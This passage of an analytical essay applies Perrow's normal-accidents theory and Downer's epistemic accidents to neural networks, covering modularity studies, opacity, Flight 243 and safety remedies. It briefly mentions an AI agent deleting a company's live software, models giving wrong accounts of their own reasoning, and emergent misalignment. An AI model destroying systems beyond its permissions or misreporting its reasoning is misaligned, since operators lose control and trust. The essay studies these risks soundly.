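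The theory fits some of what researchers have found. Superposition works well when one feature is active at a time, which is common, and badly for rare combinations of features. Adversarial examples are disturbances that ordinary training does not prepare a network for. The theory does not explain why language models still work after losing an attention step, because that hardly ever happens in training or use. Scaling laws do not support the theory either. They are power laws, but they relate a model's average loss to its size and do not describe how often failures of different sizes occur.

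If the theory does hold for networks, engineers should be able to predict roughly where trouble will come from. They would expect few surprises on inputs like the training data and more on unusual ones, but they wouldn't know which unusual input will cause a failure. Perrow describes a nuclear plant in the same way, as a system where people can expect complex interactions in general but are still surprised by each one.

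### Measuring modularity

Several studies have measured how far trained networks divide into modules. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats neurons as points and weights as connections between them, and uses software to sort the neurons into clusters. It then calculates the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster, and adds up the shares to get a total called the n-cut. If a tenth of the weight leaves each of four clusters, the n-cut is 0.4. Assigning the neurons at random to four equal clusters would give an n-cut of about 3, because about three quarters of the weight would leave each one.

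A low n-cut could reflect only the sizes of the weights. To rule this out, the study compares each trained network with 320 copies with the weights within each layer shuffled. All the networks trained to recognise pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies. So did about two thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks had a higher n-cut than all their copies, meaning they were less clustered. The study concludes that trained networks are still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

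*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extends the method to large image classifiers and finds that they are reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Networks trained with dropout, or pruned by deleting weights, were often more clustered. Engineers therefore have some control over modularity, even though they do not choose the modules. But beating a shuffled copy is a low standard, because a network can be more modular than chance and still have strong connections between all its clusters.

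*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) adds that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from an engineer's idea of a functional module. A cluster of strongly connected neurons may have no single identifiable job, and a job may be shared by neurons that don't form a cluster. Researchers found the groups in the addition network by looking at the neurons' frequencies. A search for dense connections might have missed them, because all the groups take their input from the same 128 numbers.

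Functional modules matter more for Perrow's question because engineers base their expectations on what a part does. The 2026 experiments on feature clusters and on removing circuits from GPT-2 Small give mixed evidence on whether language models have such modules. An engineer can reasonably expect related features to affect one another, but cannot yet assume that unrelated features don't.

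## Is opacity a different property from interactive complexity?

Engineers usually call a network opaque when they cannot tell which of its parts affect which others. They mean that they cannot know or follow its steps or the reasons for them. This resembles half of Perrow's definition of a complex interaction, which is that people cannot see it or cannot make sense of it in time. Several writers on AI have inferred interactive complexity directly from opacity, although a single part can be opaque even if its connections with everything else are simple and familiar.

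### From black boxes to normal accidents

Maas describes complex systems as those with "many interlocking parts, 'black-boxed' processing units, or hidden interactions". The "or" makes this much broader than Perrow's definition, because one black box would be enough to make a system complex. The closest entry to black-boxing in Perrow's list of contrasts is limited understanding, which is only one of eight tendencies.

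Maas concludes that emerging AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents, but several of the reasons have little to do with how parts interact. One is that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Errors in a large program have many chances to combine, but a network's learned behaviour is in its weights, not its code. Another reason is that networks can be stochastic, or partly random, but randomness alone doesn't make interactions hard to understand. Dice are random too, and their interactions are easy to understand. Maas also says that nobody can formally prove how a network will behave. That is too strong, since Yip and colleagues later proved limits on the error of one step in a small network.

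Maas also uses "common-mode" differently from Perrow, who uses it for a part that serves several others. Maas says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, biased training data, a hostile input or a virus. That uncertainty makes errors hard to diagnose, but it could arise in a system with no shared parts. A shared part can also fail in a way everyone understands, as when a power cut puts out the lights on a whole street.

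Maas is more convincing about near misses. Operators of dangerous equipment learn a lot from them, but with an opaque system they may not know what a near miss looks like. Interactions that they could have learned to expect would then stay unfamiliar. This is a plausible way for opacity to cause interactive complexity, which it could do only if the two were different properties. Maas is also writing about whole systems of sensors, algorithms and human operators. An opaque part can make such a system more complex, as the perception model did in the Tempe crash, without being complex inside.

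### Translation in one step

Bianchi and colleagues say that deep networks have "unknown complexity", because nobody can directly interpret the outcome for new inputs. They also call AI systems highly complex, but that doesn't follow, because a system we can't see inside could be complex or simple. We can't tell which from the number of parameters either.

Their best example is machine translation, where one network replaced a series of separate steps, each followed by a check. Suppose an older program receives "The old man the boats", which means that old people crew the boats, and wrongly tags "man" as a noun. A check could detect that the sentence has no verb and stop the error before the program looks up any words. A modern network has no such checkpoint, so an engineer sees only that the final translation is wrong.

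Whether this change made translation more complex depends on what we count. RVS uses "interactive complexity" to mean how complex the interfaces between parts are. The older program had an interface between each step and the next, while the network, if we count it as one part, has none, so by that standard translation became simpler. But counting interfaces doesn't reflect that the information once passed between steps now passes between layers, where nobody has set up any checks.

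The example shows a loss of both insight and slack. A check that holds back a bad result is a buffer, so part of what Bianchi and colleagues describe is tighter coupling. The example doesn't show that the network's inner parts surprise engineers more often than the old steps did. Those steps could combine badly too. If each of three steps handled 95 per cent of sentences correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 86 per cent of sentences would get through all three correctly. A single network could do better than that even if its engineers couldn't tell where any particular mistake arose.

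Bianchi and colleagues also mention that Facebook's translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led to the arrest of an innocent man. We know the output and the harm, but not how the network's layers produced that output. The cause may have been an unexpected interaction, or the system may have learned from too few examples of the phrase.

They add a property they call incompleteness to Perrow's framework. AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of accuracy, and a system that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Incompleteness distinguishes AI systems from most engineering, but it is separate from both opacity and complexity. A tourist's phrasebook, for example, is very incomplete, yet anyone can read it, and its entries don't interact. Incompleteness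 is most dangerous when people misjudge a system's limits. An engineer who has tested a network on one kind of data may have good reasons to think it will work on another kind and still be wrong.

### What Perrow wrote about limited understanding

Two rows of Perrow's table, indirect information and limited understanding, are about opacity. He also says of transformation processes that "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why" (extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*). *Book Review Normal Accidents*, the Ohio University summary, adds that people typically can't see what is going on inside such processes, and that they usually have a better chance of learning from accidents in assembly work, such as putting up a bridge.

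Perrow does not say whether opacity is a cause of complexity, a symptom of it or a part of it, and there is some support for each reading. Opacity looks like a cause when someone who doesn't know why a reaction works cannot foresee how it will affect the rest of the plant. However, when Perrow explains why small failures spread unexpectedly in transformation systems, he blames complexity and tight coupling, not ignorance of why the process works. Opacity looks like a symptom in his example of a chemical plant with a misleading temperature reading. An engineer there wrote that the relationships between the heat exchangers were sometimes obscure to operators "because of the many variations", which suggests that the complexity caused the confusion. Opacity looks like a part of complexity in the second half of the definition on page 78.

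These readings are compatible because opacity can belong to an interaction or to a process. An interaction is complex partly because people cannot make sense of it in time. If they cannot explain a process, such as a chemical reaction, complex interactions are more likely but not inevitable. Perrow distinguishes the two when he discusses the same chemical plant. He tells the reader to note the number of complex interactions, then some design problems and a set of stuck louvers, and finally the "lack of understanding of the particular dynamics of small parts". Listing this separately suggests that he did not consider it another name for complex interactions.

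Downer still sees a gap in Perrow's account. Transformation processes are "known unknowns", because engineers realise that they do not fully understand them. Perrow's theory does not cover engineers' mistakes about things they believe they do understand. People can make both kinds of mistake with trained networks. Everyone who builds a network knows that much of how it works is unexplained, but people also form definite beliefs about what it will do, mostly from testing it.

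### Accounts of opacity

Philosophers have defined opacity without mentioning accidents. In 2009 Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Large networks seem essentially opaque to people by this definition. A model with seven billion weights does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token, and a person doing one every second without sleeping would need about 440 years to finish a single token.

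But Humphreys's definition concerns only the relevant elements of a process. If a handful of features explained an answer, a person might know everything relevant about it without following each multiplication. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the elements interact or whether anyone expected them to. A computer that adds up ten billion numbers performs more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime, yet those steps are about as linear, in Perrow's sense, as steps can be.

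Humphreys's definition of opacity, like Perrow's definition of interactive complexity, refers to particular people at a particular time. The network that adds modulo 113 became much less opaque after Nanda and colleagues studied it.

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning handles so many variables at once that its methods do not match the way people reason. Secrecy can make even a very linear system opaque. If a bank scores loan applicants by adding up secret points for income and savings, the applicants cannot follow the process, but the bank's staff could check any score on paper. Secrecy and the inability to read code mostly do not affect the engineers whose understanding counts in Perrow's test, which leaves the mismatch with human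 reasoning as the relevant source of opacity.

Kathleen Creel's 2020 account is the most useful for comparing a network with a power station. Creel distinguishes three things people may know about a program: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran it on particular data. The engineers at Three Mile Island had the equivalent of the first two, since they had drawings of the plant and knew what each valve was for. The operators lacked the third, because they did not know that the relief valve was open.

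A neural network is nearly the opposite case. An engineer with full access can record everything that happens in a run, and the code for the arithmetic is fairly short, but nobody knows most of the algorithm that the weights carry out. The two cases therefore meet the same half of Perrow's definition for different reasons.

### Is opacity a choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, objects to calling computer systems inscrutable at all. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and other people can examine that decision by looking at the system's goals and design, and at how its outcomes depend on its inputs, even if nobody can trace the mechanism. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed people are more likely to repay loans. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily exploit the pattern. Kroll says a proper review should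 reject such a model, and reviewers could do so without understanding every weight.

On this view, a company that deploys a system without adequate grounds for trusting it commits malpractice, and should not be able to excuse itself by calling the system a black box. An essay on AIhub extends the argument to AI agents. According to the essay, if an agent deletes a company's live software, people chose the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and blaming "autonomous behavior" hides those decisions.

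Kroll is right about responsibility, and the argument is especially strong against secrecy, which a company can end at any time. But a technology can have a property even though people chose to use it. Perrow also thought that elites were choosing to build risky systems, and he didn't think this made the systems less complex. Engineers could choose something other than a large network, but once they have chosen one, they can't understand it just by deciding to. Kroll concedes that learned systems are, "as a general matter, difficult to understand at a mechanistic level".

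The main disagreement is over how much people can learn from outcomes. Kroll trusts careful validation more than explanations of single decisions, which may be "just-so" stories that lend support to a faulty system. Evidence that models' accounts of their own reasoning are often wrong supports this caution about explanations. But validation depends on which inputs people think to try, so it may miss a rare, harmful combination. Kroll answers the claim that complexity causes inscrutability by arguing that complexity, too, is a choice, and that complex aviation systems still come with robust safety guarantees. But in 1988, one of aviation's safeguards failed in a way that its engineers had good reason to think impossible.

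### The roof of Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet, leaving first-class passengers strapped to their seats under open sky. The pilots managed to land, but the accident killed a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, and injured 65 people. Downer uses this case to introduce the idea of an epistemic accident.

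Boeing had prepared for a torn fuselage by dividing the aircraft's metal skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect any crack. If the skin tore, a single panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out safely. For extra safety, the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, across two panels. Engineers also believed that metal fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them long before they reached that length.

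Tests supported these beliefs. Boeing expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. The holes stayed under 40 inches and the skin flapped open as planned. Boeing also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks.

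Unlike the aircraft in the laboratory, the one in Hawaii dated from 1969, flew in warm, salty air, and had flaws in the glue between its sheets of aluminium. Salt water crept between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes. Because the holes were in a line, neighbouring cracks could suddenly join into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

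Downer defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technological assumption turns out to be false, even though people had logical reasons to hold it beforehand. The definition excludes accidents caused by carelessness, and engineers can't avoid all epistemic accidents by testing more. Downer (2019) explains why in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, using what philosophers call the problem of relevance. Countless factors might affect a test's result, but testers can control only some of them, so they have to assume that the others don't matter. Another test could check that assumption, but it would depend on assumptions of its own.

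The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant may be another example. Its flood defences worked as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami because they had underestimated the largest possible earthquake. Regulators then assessed the defences with models based on the same belief about earthquakes, so the assessment could not reveal the error. (Downer admits that seismologists may have known better by the time of the accident.) Developers of neural networks run a similar risk when they take their test questions from the same source as their training data.

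Other tests leave out something that later proves important. In the 1990s, a German company altered a soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. Early safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in living soil, it interacted with the other microbes, and the wheat plants died within two weeks. Repeating the earlier tests could not have revealed this danger, because sterile soil has no other microbes. People still dispute how close the bacterium came to a release, and the lead researcher withdrew a claim that the American authorities had approved field trials.

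### How epistemic accidents differ from normal ones

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points, which the table gives in plain words.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Could engineers have foreseen it? | No, because too many small faults could combine | No, because their reasons for the false belief were good |
| Where is it most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
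| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until people correct the belief |
| Does it challenge engineers' theories? | Rarely, since everyone knows that valves stick | Yes |
| Do engineers learn much from it? | Little | A lot |

The last row seems to understate what people can learn from normal accidents. Perrow thought people had made many industrial processes more linear by learning from experience, which they could not have done if they had learned from accidents only that unlikely things happen.

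The classification of Flight 243 is also debatable. Downer says that Perrow would have to call it a component failure accident, because a single structural element gave way from a known cause. But small cracks combined in a way that nobody had expected, and each was hard or impossible to detect early. If each crack or rivet hole counts as a part, this fits Perrow's definition of a complex interaction quite well. So we can describe the accident as one opaque part that failed or as many parts that interacted, depending on the level of detail, as with a network. The boundary is unclear in other cases too, since Downer counts the failures of the DC-10 airliner's cargo door as epistemic accidents, while Perrow's book treats them as normal accidents.

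Emergent misalignment is closer to the right-hand column. It showed that a single reasonable belief about fine-tuning was false, and it didn't require several faults to coincide. A case where two harmless features happen to occur together and produce a false feature is more like the left-hand column.

The row on repetition needs a correction for software. Downer argues that the exact faults of Three Mile Island might never coincide again, even if the same plant ran for ten thousand years. But a company may run thousands of identical copies of a network, and a combination of features that causes an error in one copy will tend to cause it in all of them, given a similar input. A network could therefore have something like a normal accident repeatedly.

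Neural networks also do badly on Downer's criterion of innovation, because AI developers often replace a model within months. Aircraft makers, by contrast, were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, despite the advantages, because they would have had to give up decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages. In 1980, the head of the American aviation regulator told Congress that understanding aircraft takes fifty to seventy years.

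### Four combinations

If opacity and interactive complexity are different properties, there should be examples of each without the other. In the table below, a system is opaque if engineers with full access and plenty of time could not fully explain how it works. A looser definition that only required operators to be confused at the critical moment would make every complex system opaque.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
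|---|---|---|
| Not opaque | An assembly line | An oil tanker |
| Opaque | A new composite panel for an aircraft | A chemical plant |

On an assembly line, people know what each machine does. They may lose a day's production to a breakdown, but they will understand why.

The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis shows that a system can be complex without being opaque. The leak and the fire involved only familiar physics, and explaining them afterwards required no new theory. The crew understood how oil behaves, but they could not have known that a slight jolt had let oil into the pump room. They later sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil, perhaps because they did not realise that oil was burning.

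A composite panel is the reverse case. Downer says that a sheet of advanced composite is simple in Perrow's sense, however sophisticated the material, because it has few interacting elements. It is risky because it is new, and engineers cannot fully explain how it will age. But a panel contains a huge number of fibres, which might interact as the cracks in the Boeing did, so the example works only if we treat the panel as one part, as the people who assemble and fly the aircraft usually do. Perrow himself thought that exotic new materials had helped to make flying safer. Both may be right, since a stronger material can prevent many known failures while introducing a few unknown ones.

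Perrow's chemical plant belongs in the last cell. Several of its units affected one another unexpectedly, and the engineers misunderstood how unburned fuel behaved in one part of the process. If they had understood the fuel, the louvers would still have been stuck, and simpler connections between the units would not have corrected the misleading temperature reading.

Large trained networks are opaque, but that doesn't establish that they are interactively complex. It does make interactive complexity somewhat more likely, because people are worse at anticipating interactions between parts they cannot explain. Maas and Bianchi et al. can therefore treat opacity as evidence of interactive complexity, though it is weaker evidence than they suggest.

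### Different remedies

Dobbe (2022) points out in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that people disagree on how to diagnose and eliminate the new hazards of AI systems. Some of this disagreement may come from treating opacity and interactive complexity as the same problem.

Perrow's remedy for interactive complexity in *Accidents, Normal* is to redesign dangerous systems so that their interactions are more linear and their parts more loosely coupled, or to scale them back or abandon them. Dulac and colleagues think that engineers can do more of this than Perrow allowed. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited contact between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. Engineers can also use plugs that fit only the right socket, or provide lifeboats without predicting every way a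 ship might sink. None of these measures requires a better explanation of how the parts work.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest something similar for a car that lets a language model operate its controls. A screen would ask the driver to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling between the model and the car. This might work for opening a window, but not for emergency braking, which can't wait for confirmation. Asking for confirmation would not make the model less opaque either, since the driver would know what the model was about to do but not why.

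Opacity calls for better theory, testing and experience. Kroll recommends that developers write down what a system is for and test whether it meets those requirements, so that outsiders can review the tests as well as the code. After Flight 243, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue and maintenance crews knew what to look for. No similar accident has followed. They could learn this only because the aircraft landed. When metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner in 1954, the wreckage sank and investigators could not find the cause. Another Comet crashed for the same reason four months later. Investigating epistemic accidents is especially valuable because the false belief behind them will keep causing accidents until somebody corrects it.

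Maas advises regulators to reduce either the coupling or the opacity of AI systems wherever possible. The two are not interchangeable, and a measure that helps with one problem can make another worse. Maas warns that monitoring software and automatic tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways. A monitor that reads a network's activations might therefore make the network less opaque but the whole system more complex. The switch to translation by a single network had roughly the opposite effect, because it removed both the interfaces between the steps and the places where people could see what was happening.

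Using varied designs involves a similar trade-off. Maas recommends different AI designs so that one flaw cannot make every system fail at once, but people learn more slowly about each design if they spread their experience over many. *Book Review Normal Accidents* reports that at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, operators had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of those were with reactors as large as the one that melted.
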